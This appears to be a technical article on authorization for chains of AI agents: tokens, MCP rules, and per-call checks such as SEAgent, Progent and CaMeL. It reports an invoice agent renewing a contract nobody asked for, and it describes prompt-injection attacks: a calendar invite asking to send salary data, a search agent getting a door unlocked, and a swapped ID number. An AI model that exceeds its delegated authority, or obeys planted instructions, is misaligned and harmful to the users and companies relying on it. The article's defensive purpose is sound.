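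In that case, too, Mascellino reports that an attacker could obtain credentials only if the customer had attached a role to the interpreter. BeyondTrust advises against attaching one if the code doesn't need access to AWS. If the wholesaler's interpreter only adds up columns of figures, it can run without a role, and an attacker who exploits the next flaw will find no cloud credentials in it to steal.

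## Giving each agent an identity and narrowing its authority

An execution role sets the most that an agent may do, but most tasks need much less. For example, the records editor's role covers every customer of the kitchen wholesaler, while an address change concerns only one. A role also doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. A company can deal with both problems by giving each agent its own identity and issuing a narrower credential for each task. Most of these techniques predate language models, but no finished standard combines them for chains of agents.

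### Whose authority an agent uses

An agent can act with the authority of the user who started the task, the authority of a service account that several agents share, or its own authority combined with the user's.

Running an agent with the user's authority, as ServiceNow's agents do by default, takes the least work because the permissions already exist, and users can't use the agent to exceed their own access. But what the agent can access then depends on who starts it, as Costello's test showed. The logs also become harder to interpret. *Back to the Future*, by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent with a person's credentials can impersonate that person, which makes it hard to prove afterwards who did what.

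*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) offers a partial fix for coding agents that run on engineers' laptops. AWS recently began letting companies pass details from their sign-in system into its activity logs. Steele uses this to mark each action as the engineer's or the agent's, and to identify the agent's session. The method relies on labels that coding agents attach when they launch a tool. Steele notes that agents generally aren't malicious and don't hide, but a hijacked one might remove its label. The method is therefore better for explaining incidents, such as a missing storage bucket, than for catching attackers.

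A shared service account has fixed permissions, so an agent using it doesn't gain more access when an administrator covers for the support manager. The account also works at night, when no user is signed in. However, everyone who can use the agent gains whatever the account can access, and the logs can't show which agent acted. Giving each agent its own account fixes the logging problem, but users can still use an agent to get access they don't have themselves.

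Under the combined option, a service allows an action only if the agent and the user could each take it. Adding the limits of the task gives

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

where each $P$ is a set of permissions. The records editor has 6. Suppose the support manager has 3 of those: reading customer records, changing them, and reading orders. An address change needs only one, so the agent gets one. If an administrator with all 6 starts the same task, the agent still gets only one.

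This rule can block work that used to go through. In the wholesaler's inventory, only sales staff and the customers themselves can change customer records, so the support manager's address changes would fail until the sales manager gave him that right. With a shared account, nobody would have noticed that he lacked it.

AWS recommends a version of the combined option, in which agents have their own identities and pass along the user's details in signed tokens without taking the user's credentials. This is probably the best choice for most office work, but every service has to handle both identities, and many older systems check only one account. A job that runs overnight with no user present still needs its own account, with permissions for only that job.

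### From a manager's request to a sub-agent's token

Suppose the support manager signs in and asks the orchestrator to deal with ticket 812. The company's identity provider, which handles sign-ins, issues a signed token that names the manager and lists the orchestrator as its audience, meaning the program that should receive it. The signature lets a service detect any change to the token.

If the orchestrator passed this token to every sub-agent, they would all have the same authority, and the logs would show only the manager. Token exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth (RFC 8693), avoids this. The orchestrator presents the manager's token and its own credential to a token service, which issues a new token. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the new token keeps the two identities in separate fields, usually `sub` for the user and `act` for the agent acting for the user. Another exchange produces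 a token for the records editor and adds a level to the `act` field. The token the database receives therefore shows that the editor is acting for the orchestrator, which is acting for the manager.

The tokens for this ticket might look like this.

| Agent | Acting for | What the token permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Support manager | Read ticket 812; change that customer's delivery address; email that customer | 30 minutes |
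| Ticket reader | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Read ticket 812 and its attachments | 5 minutes |
| Records editor | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Change that customer's delivery address | 5 minutes |
| Mail sender | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Email that customer | 5 minutes |

The invoice payer gets no token, because nothing in the request concerns payments.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes the most common mistake in setting up a token exchange. The token service has to check that the incoming token was meant for the agent presenting it, but administrators often configure it to look for the final destination instead. The incoming token doesn't name that destination, so the check fails, and an administrator might be tempted to turn it off. A program could then exchange a token meant for another program.

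#### Making each token narrower

Recording who delegated to whom does not reduce anyone's authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about token exchange, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further: an agent may request and receive a token with more authority than the previous agent in the chain had. If $A_i$ is the authority in the $i$-th token, the company wants

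$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i$$

at every hand-over. The token service can refuse any request that breaks this rule, but only if an administrator has configured it to. To test it, the administrator can have an agent ask for one permission more than its current token contains.

The same test should confirm that the new token lists every agent in the chain. The token exchange standard allows a nested record of the chain, but a service can leave it out. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of token, says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this criticism applies only to services that omit the nested record.

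#### Binding the token to its holder

A thief can use a stolen token even if it names the agent it was issued to. Two standards prevent this by tying the token to a private key, which the agent never sends. With mutual TLS, the agent and the service prove their identities to each other with certificates when they connect, and the service accepts the token only if the agent's certificate matches the one tied to the token. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent signs a short statement for each request, and the service checks the signature against the key specified in the token. Mutual TLS suits a company that already issues certificates to its servers. DPoP is often easier when requests pass through equipment that opens a new connection.

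Both methods depend on how well the company protects the key. In one test, Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's identity along with the stolen token, and the token worked. Binding also doesn't stop a confused deputy, which presents its own valid token.

#### Short lives and revocation

A short lifetime limits the damage someone can do with a stolen token. A thief who steals a five-minute token at a random moment can use it for two and a half minutes on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day token. According to NIST, some companies run short-lived agents without realizing that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. Short lifetimes are inconvenient for jobs that wait for someone's approval, because the agent has to request a new token afterwards. But the token service can then check that the manager still has the right to delegate the job.

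Revocation means cancelling authority before it expires. It is difficult with signed tokens because a service can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, so it may accept a cancelled token. Token exchange makes revocation harder still. Each exchange creates a new token, so cancelling the orchestrator's token might leave the records editor's token valid. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it. This requires a record of which token came from which, and every enforcement point has to check that record.

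The wholesaler's threat model requires that the finance manager can stop the invoice payer within five minutes. If the payer's tokens last no more than five minutes, issuing no new ones is enough. If they last longer, the payment service must check a list of cancelled tokens before every payment.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

*HDP* (2026) points out that token exchange requires a new token at every handover and a token service that is always reachable. A capability token avoids both requirements because the agent holding it can add limits to it directly. These tokens are a modern form of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

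The best-known kind is the macaroon, which dates from 2014. The service starts with a secret key $k$ and a token identifier, and computes a signature with a keyed hash function $H$. Each new limit $c_i$, called a caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

$$s_0 = H(k, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. Suppose the orchestrator has a macaroon for customer records and adds two caveats, "customer 4172 only" and "delivery address only". It computes each new signature from the previous one, then gives the resulting token to the records editor. To remove a caveat, the editor would need an earlier signature, which it can't recover because $H$ can't be inverted. The database knows $k$, so it can recompute the chain of signatures, compare the last one with the token's signature and check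 that the requested update satisfies both caveats.

Any service that verifies a macaroon this way needs the secret key, so the design works best when one organisation runs all the services. Biscuit, a newer format, instead uses public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to issue tokens. Biscuit expresses its limits in Datalog, a language for logical rules, which allows precise limits but adds software to every service that checks tokens. *InterSAGE* (2026) criticises *AIP*, whose tokens can use Biscuit, for this added software.

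*AIP* itself recommends ordinary OAuth for people signing in to services within one organisation, because the software is mature and widely supported. The wholesaler's choice of how to narrow authority between agents will probably depend on which tokens its existing products accept.

A capability token lets an agent narrow its authority but doesn't force it to. A hijacked orchestrator could skip both caveats and hand the records editor its full token. Dantuluri and Sundi's rule that authority can never grow doesn't prevent this, because passing on the same authority satisfies the rule. The first grant therefore matters most, since if the manager's request produces a token for one ticket, a careless hand-over exposes only that ticket. The token service can also enforce a fixed limit for each sub-agent, such as never issuing the mail sender a token that covers payments.

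### Eight requirements and no complete standard

Dantuluri and Sundi turn their security goals into eight requirements and judge which of nine standards can meet each one. The nine include OpenID Connect, the usual sign-in standard built on OAuth, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity that renews automatically.

| Requirement | What it means | Standards that fully provide it |
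|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance | Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| 2. Narrowing | A hand-over can reduce authority but never increase it | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| 3. Binding | A token works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| 4. Short life | Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP authorization |
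| 5. Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| 6. Revocation | Cancelled authority promptly stops working everywhere | None |
| 7. Audit | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a chain of delegation | None |
| 8. Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides what to allow, never the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard fully provides more than three of the eight. A company that adopted all nine standards would still have to fill the gaps in revocation and audit itself. It would also have to make the standards work together, because none of them specifies a token that grants narrower authority at each handoff, works only for its holder, expires quickly and is checked outside the model.

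The researchers based these scores on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite readers to challenge individual entries. Some look doubtful. A second table in the same paper lists MCP as having partial rotation and revocation but no audit, while the table of standards shows the opposite on all three. The overall conclusion is better supported, because *AI Identity* separately reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the person who granted it. A company can use the eight requirements as a checklist without accepting every score.

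### Testing a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorization broker of about 160 lines to show that the techniques work together. The broker sits between agents and tools, issues a new token at each hand-over, and checks every tool call against the caller's token.

In 2,000 artificial scenarios, the broker cut the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could take from 8,100 to an average of 1.5, limiting it to exactly the task it had been delegated. The average would be higher at a company that used the same software but delegated broader tasks.

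The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a caveat or using a token descended from a cancelled one. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens too, but this is weaker evidence because random forgeries almost never get past a modern signature. On a laptop, each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4. A token service on a network would be slower, but the delay would still usually be small compared with the model's response time.

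More importantly, the test involved no live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any real agent framework or released the code. Every scenario also started with a precisely defined task. In an office, somebody has to turn "deal with this ticket" into a list of permitted actions, and the test doesn't measure how hard that is or how well a person or program could do it. I would still treat the result as good evidence that narrow tokens confine an agent once somebody has written them.

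### What MCP's authorization rules cover

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so its rules determine much of the access control a company gets without building its own broker. The first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, and another in June 2025 required servers to check that a token was meant for them. Anthropic says the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, hardens authorization further.

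Despite these changes, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow its rules if they use authorization. The rules don't apply to local servers, which an agent's software starts on the same machine.

The main protection is the audience check, in which a server accepts only tokens issued for it. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires an agent's software to name the server it wants to use whenever it requests a token, and requires the server to validate the tokens it receives. If the wholesaler's customer database and payment service each have an MCP server, the payment server should reject a token stolen from the database server. The wholesaler should confirm that the service issuing the tokens supports the check, because the protection is incomplete without that support.

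Dantuluri and Sundi find two gaps in the July rules: they don't require authority to shrink from one agent to the next, and they don't require a record of the chain of agents behind a request. Under MCP alone, the customer database could verify that the records editor's token was valid and intended for the database, but it would have no record of the orchestrator's or the manager's involvement.

#### How many servers have no lock at all

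Optional rules are easy to skip. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the study of 7,973 live MCP servers that Dantuluri and Sundi cite. The researchers found 28,715 possible servers through search engines that index internet-connected devices, then contacted each one to confirm which were live. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and about 30% used OAuth.

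The 40% figure somewhat overstates the danger. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer system, exposed by mistake, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and telephone numbers. The study covers only servers visible from the public internet, so it can't show how many servers inside company networks lack authentication.

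Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the 119 OAuth servers they tested. The most common type affected 96.6% of the servers and involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with a server automatically. This is convenient when many different agents need to connect, but attackers can use it too. The sample probably leans towards weaker servers, because the researchers tested only servers that allowed automatic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls.

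In 81 of the 119, the MCP server also used its own access to call an outside service for the user, so servers that accept delegated authority often pass it on. All of this research predates the July 2026 revision, whose new rules may reduce some of the flaws. But operators who never turned on the optional checks could still leave them off.

### Products and standards still in progress

AWS announced per-agent identities on 1 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that every agent and sub-agent will get its own credentials, and that AWS's stated principle is to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". The first announcements didn't explain how this would work.

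*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from 5 December, describes how the preview uses SPIFFE and compares a running program's actual characteristics with a template before issuing a credential. It works with AgentCore's agents and gateways. Signed tokens last up to an hour, while certificates last 12 hours by default, though administrators can shorten this to one hour. AWS's token service can also limit access to a period between 15 minutes and 12 hours. Even 15 minutes is too long for the wholesaler's five-minute goal, so the finance manager would need another way to stop a payment agent.

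The preview is free and available in all of AWS's commercial regions, but a company should be cautious about relying on a preview for production systems. It also solves only part of the problem, because, as KBY Technologies points out, an agent with a broad role can do everything that role allows, whatever its identity. For example, an agent with AgentCore's old default role would still be dangerous even if its identity were verified.

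Microsoft and Okta, whose sign-in systems many companies already use, both announced products for managing agents in 2025. In May, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in the directory that holds employees' accounts. Okta followed in June with Cross App Access, which lets a company's identity provider control connections between agents and applications. Buyers should ask which features are in general release and whether a sub-agent can receive less authority than the agent that called it, since a separate identity doesn't guarantee this.

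Many of the underlying standards are finished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) completed token exchange and the mutual TLS method in 2020, and DPoP in 2023. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies, is still a draft, although it mostly consolidates established practice. NIST describes several newer specifications as emerging or developing. Of these, Transaction Tokens come closest to what agent chains need, because they aim to carry authorization details along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks on the way. *HDP*, which records the human origin of a task in a single token, is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, so its status doesn't imply IETF endorsement.

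NIST's own project is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration of how existing standards apply to agents and asked for comments by 2 April. More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, provides a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but is still seeking help to decide the project's scope. NIST also began a series of blog posts, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

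*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. If the wholesaler's orchestrator deals with a courier company's agent, the wholesaler may have to work out the terms with the courier. A complete standard could take a long time, but companies can already use finished standards to issue separate identities, short-lived tokens and narrower permissions.

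### Reducing the ticket reader's reach to 3

In the wholesaler's threat model, the ticket reader had a reach of 8 because it had 2 permissions of its own and could call the records editor, which had 6. This assumed that the editor would use its full role for any caller.

With a token for each task, the ticket reader keeps its 2 permissions and passes on only the right to change the delivery address on one customer's record. Its reach is now 2 + 1 = 3. The improvement is larger than this count suggests, because changing one record and changing every record each count as one permission. If the wholesaler has 20,000 customers, a hijacked ticket reader could previously have had any of their addresses changed, and now it can have only one changed.

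The ticket reader's reach of 3 depends on two details that are easy to get wrong. The right it delegates must come from the support manager's request, because the ticket reader can't delegate authority it wasn't given. The customer database must also accept only the narrow token. If it accepts the records editor's ordinary role as well, a hijacked editor can ignore the token, and the ticket reader's reach returns to 8.

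Each token also has to be tied to the right customer. If the ticket reader's model takes the customer number from the ticket's text, a stranger can type in another customer's number, and the system will issue a narrow token for the wrong record. The wholesaler can avoid this by having ordinary code take the number from the web shop account that filed the ticket, before any model reads the ticket. Emailed tickets aren't tied to a web shop account, so an employee would have to confirm the customer.

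### Misuse that a narrow token still permits

Suppose the token covers the right customer, but a thief has got into that customer's web shop account and files a ticket asking for deliveries to go to his address. The records editor changes only the delivery address, on only that record, within five minutes. Every signature is valid, and the log correctly traces the change to the support manager. The token service could not distinguish the thief's address from a genuine one because it approved a type of action on a particular record before anyone knew the new address.

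A hijacked records editor could do the same harm without a stolen account. Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the attacks their broker blocked. But the broker checks only whether an action is within the token's limits, so the blocked action must have been outside them. AWS tells customers to assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

Narrow tokens don't prevent harmful combinations of permissions either. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email, which also lets it email a confidential document to an outsider. The wholesaler could split the two permissions between agents, but if the first agent can pass text to the second, the second can still email out the document's contents. Repetition causes a similar problem. An agent allowed to refund up to $50 at a time can pay out $10,000 in 200 refunds unless something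 tracks and limits the total.

Surapani and colleagues describe limiting such accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A token could include a maximum number of uses, but a service would still have to count them, and services that accept the same token would have to share the count. Stopping a harmful combination of actions also requires a record of what the agent has already done. The telephone check in the wholesaler's threat model could catch the thief's address, as long as staff call a number that was on file before the request arrived.

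## Checking each action before it runs

A narrowly scoped token limits an agent before the work starts, but some misuse shows only in the details of a single call, such as the account a payment goes to. A company can catch some of this misuse with a policy enforcement point that examines every call just before it runs. To do this well, the enforcement point needs information about what the user asked for and where the call's details came from.

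### What a valid credential doesn't show

An agent can misuse a valid credential even when there is no attacker. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The company may well permit a payment of that amount to that vendor, but renewing a contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make. An employee would have passed the decision to someone else, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover renewals.

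Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token proves that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation or the recipient fits the current task. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check before each action lets the agent read the calendar, because the task covers that, and labels the text of the invitations as untrusted. The check then blocks the agent from looking up the salary, because the task doesn't cover the HR system and the request came from untrusted text. It blocks the outgoing email on similar grounds, and it doesn't have to recognize the planted text as an attack to do so.

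### What agent frameworks check by default

Some developers build agents with a framework, a code library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Two audits in 2026 looked at what popular frameworks check before running a tool.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused checks: capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can use at all, and per-call authorization, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. A framework may also check the format of a bank account number, but a thief's account number would pass that check.

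The audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All had capability gating, but none had per-call authorization by default. LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit adds a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

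Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, two other frameworks called CrewAI and AutoGen, and the MCP authorization rules. Neither audit ran everything it judged.

| Software | Auditor | Method | Default check on whether a call is authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Both | Mellafe Zuvic read the code of both and ran LangChain; Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph | None |
| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the code and ran it | None |
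| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public code only | None on the values in a payment |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the code only | None |
| MCP authorization rules | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the specification only | Partial; servers check the token |

The tests that did run used scripted requests instead of a live model. This is reasonable because the auditors were testing how a framework handles a bad request, not how often a model makes one. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, the scripted request was to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system.

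Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a checking program built for the study, which refused it because the new account wasn't on an approved list. ScopeGate also enforces a maximum amount and refuses any tool not listed in its rules. People have to write those rules, since a model that could edit the list of approved accounts could add the thief's. ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an automated attacker that learned from each refusal. It also let through all 10 legitimate requests in one test, but 10 is too few to show much about how often it blocks legitimate requests. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. A company that writes its own check is likely to find similar bugs.

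Both audit teams offer a remedy, and Dantuluri and Sundi's employer sells one. But anyone can inspect the public code, and the two teams reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by different methods. The results apply to the versions audited, so a company should repeat the check on the version it uses.

Dantuluri and Sundi point out that these frameworks never claimed to be authorization systems, which is a fair defence of the frameworks' developers. A general-purpose library can't know which accounts the kitchen wholesaler pays. Mellafe Zuvic likewise describes the findings as designs that leave authorization to whoever builds the agent, not as vulnerabilities. The danger is that the builder assumes the framework handles authorization. A buyer can ask a supplier which component would block a correctly formatted payment to the wrong account, and who maintains the list of approved accounts.

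Cloud platforms provide only some of the checks an agent's actions need. Surapani and colleagues note that every call in Amazon's Bedrock Agents passes through AWS's permission system, which checks what the agent's role allows but has no record of the task the user delegated.

### How SEAgent follows influence between agents

A check on a single call can miss an attack that passes through several agents. SEAgent, a defence by Ji and colleagues, therefore keeps a graph of how information has moved during a request, with an arrow for every message, tool call and result.

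Before the system runs, people label each agent, tool and document store. A tool's labels include whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are trustworthy. Agents can't waive SEAgent's rules. Each rule describes a path through the graph and specifies whether SEAgent allows the action, denies it or asks the user.

The smart-home attack, in which a web search agent got a trusted agent to unlock the front door, shows how SEAgent reaches a decision.

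1. The search agent comes from an unverified source, so it has the label "unfiltered". The tool that unlocks the door has the label "high sensitivity".
2. The user sends the search agent a query, and SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to that agent.
3. The search agent asks the lock agent to open the door, which adds a second arrow.
4. The lock agent calls the unlocking tool. SEAgent adds a third arrow and pauses the call.
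5. SEAgent finds a rule that matches the path. The rule denies any call to a tool above low sensitivity if an unfiltered agent appears earlier on the path.
6. SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

A check based only on the lock agent would have allowed the call, because that agent is trusted and its job is to open the door.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two public collections of tasks with planted instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. No attack succeeded on either, whereas 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people corrected. The researchers found no large test collection for attacks between agents, so the main evidence that SEAgent stops them is the smart-home case.

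SEAgent raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks that needed one or two tools. On those that needed three or more, it raised two, a rate of 5.13%, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but that would be a poor choice for a real company because anyone can edit it.

Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but this was in a multi-agent test where the researchers had labelled nothing and enforced no policies, so checking a full set of rules may take longer. SEAgent's memory component clears the agents' context after each request, so that old text can't influence a new request unnoticed, and another model retrieves whatever the new request needs. On short single-agent tasks with two tools, this raised the average time from 1.8 to 5.6 seconds, and accuracy fell from 74% to 50%. On longer multi-agent tasks, SEAgent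 took about as long as an unprotected system and used at least 30% less text.

The wholesaler could not use SEAgent's standard rules unchanged. One of them denies any sensitive change that follows from untrusted outside content, which would block an address change that a customer requests in a ticket. The wholesaler would have to change "deny" to "ask" in that rule. It would also need to check the rules carefully for gaps, because SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. The labels are also fixed, so if the records editor copies a stranger's text into a customer database labeled "trusted", SEAgent will treat that text as trusted the next time an agent reads it.

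### Four other designs

Other researchers have built checks that rely less on a map of the whole system. Each makes some legitimate tasks harder.

#### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that its rules don't allow. A rule names a tool and can limit the values in a call, for example by allowing only one recipient. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the work goes on, so planted text could cause the model to loosen them. An ordinary program therefore compares each revision with the current rules. The system applies a revision automatically if it only removes permissions, and asks for approval if it would allow anything new.

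Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to do both. Somebody has to approve these added permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits posts to that name. If one of the emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

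On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another test collection, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the revisions in the AgentDojo test needed approval. Administrators can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but that would defeat its main protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so planted text can still distort what an agent tells its user, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

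#### PAuth: authority tied to the stated task

OAuth can let an agent transfer money, but an ordinary OAuth permission doesn't specify how much or to whom. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose PAuth, in which the user signs the task itself and each service works out which calls the task requires. Their example is an instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Chase derives the payment it should expect:

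$$\text{payment to Citi} = \frac{\text{Citi balance}}{4} \quad \text{if Citi balance} > 1000$$

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If a hijacked agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before acting.

In the researchers' tests, PAuth would have required the user's approval for all 634 calls that didn't fit the task. It let all 100 legitimate tasks run without asking for approval when their wording specified every detail. With the original wording, only 71 ran without approval, because the other 29 left out details or referred to something the service couldn't access.

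Many office requests resemble those 29. If the support manager says "deal with ticket 812", the customer database can't derive the new address from his words, so it would have to prompt him. The interruption is useful here because somebody then looks at the address. PAuth's other requirements are harder to meet. Every participating service, or a trusted proxy in front of it, must run a language model to interpret the task, and each service receives the task's full text.

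#### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

CaMeL uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted text and can't give the planner instructions. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy uses those records to allow or refuse the call.

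Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt a value the plan uses. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with an example in which a homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an identification number from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker's text replaced the number, and the agent gave access to the wrong person. A policy that refused numbers from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request.

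CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. If the instruction is to do whatever a customer requests, the planner can plan almost nothing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python that is still flexible enough to make it difficult to prove in advance how information will flow. The paper still recommends CaMeL to companies that can't retrain their models.

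#### FIDES: labels that travel with data

FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced, labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how the labels combine. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result. If support and sales staff may read a ticket, and sales and finance staff may read an invoice, a summary of both is for sales staff only:

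$$\{\text{support}, \text{sales}\} \cap \{\text{sales}, \text{finance}\} = \{\text{sales}\}$$

An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it based the decision entirely on trusted information. It may send data out if it based that decision entirely on trusted information or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

FIDES keeps untrusted text hidden from the planning model. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner read hidden text when a task requires it, but everything the planner does afterwards counts as untrusted. The planner's next payment or record change then needs a person's approval.

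The paper that introduced FIDES reports a "modest loss in utility". Kolluri and colleagues report a drop in completed tasks of up to 30% on AgentDojo for designs of this kind. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the labelled system gets no human help, while in a real company a person would normally have to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions.

#### Choosing between them

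| Design | What it checks | Tasks it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | The path by which information reached a tool | Sensitive changes based on outside content |
| Progent | The tool and the values in the call | Tasks that reveal new steps along the way |
| PAuth | Whether the call follows from the user's words | Vague requests, or requests that refer to another document |
| CaMeL | The fixed plan and the origin of each value | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
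| FIDES | Trust and readership labels | Consequential actions after reading untrusted text |

The attack figures cannot be used to rank the five designs, because the researchers used different models and test conditions. All five have trouble with the wholesaler's most routine job, in which an agent has to act on a detail legitimately supplied by a stranger. None can verify that the address in the ticket is the customer's.

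Most of the evidence also comes from prototypes. The wholesaler could start with something simpler, such as a rule in ordinary code that lets the invoice payer pay only accounts on a list maintained by the finance manager. This would block payments to unlisted accounts however the model behaved, but it wouldn't stop a false invoice from a listed supplier.

### Where to put the check

The outcome of the calendar example depends on where the check runs. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check beside the model can read the outside email address but may have no record that the address came from an invitation. A sub-agent that calls the email tool directly might also bypass this check. Nothing can bypass a check inside the email service, but the service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the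 orchestrator has access to the whole sequence but covers only calls that pass through the orchestrator.

They recommend using several layers. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the wholesaler's payment service should enforce the list of approved accounts itself. A separate check in the orchestrator could verify that the manager's request involved a payment at all.

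Systems that check each action still need narrow tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that a check can apply its rules correctly and yet authorize the wrong party if it relies on a forged, stolen or overly broad credential.

### How far training and filters can help

These checks matter because models can't reliably refuse planted instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that refusal can't stop some attacks, because they contain nothing that looks like an attack. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent that can't check whether the approval is real can't tell whether the sentence is harmless or fraudulent.

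The proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one legitimate and one created by an attacker. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore refuses legitimate requests with probability $1-p$ and carries out attacks with probability $p$, so reducing one error rate increases the other by the same amount.

The title includes the word "may", and the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance system, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but expect attackers to find claims that no available source can verify.

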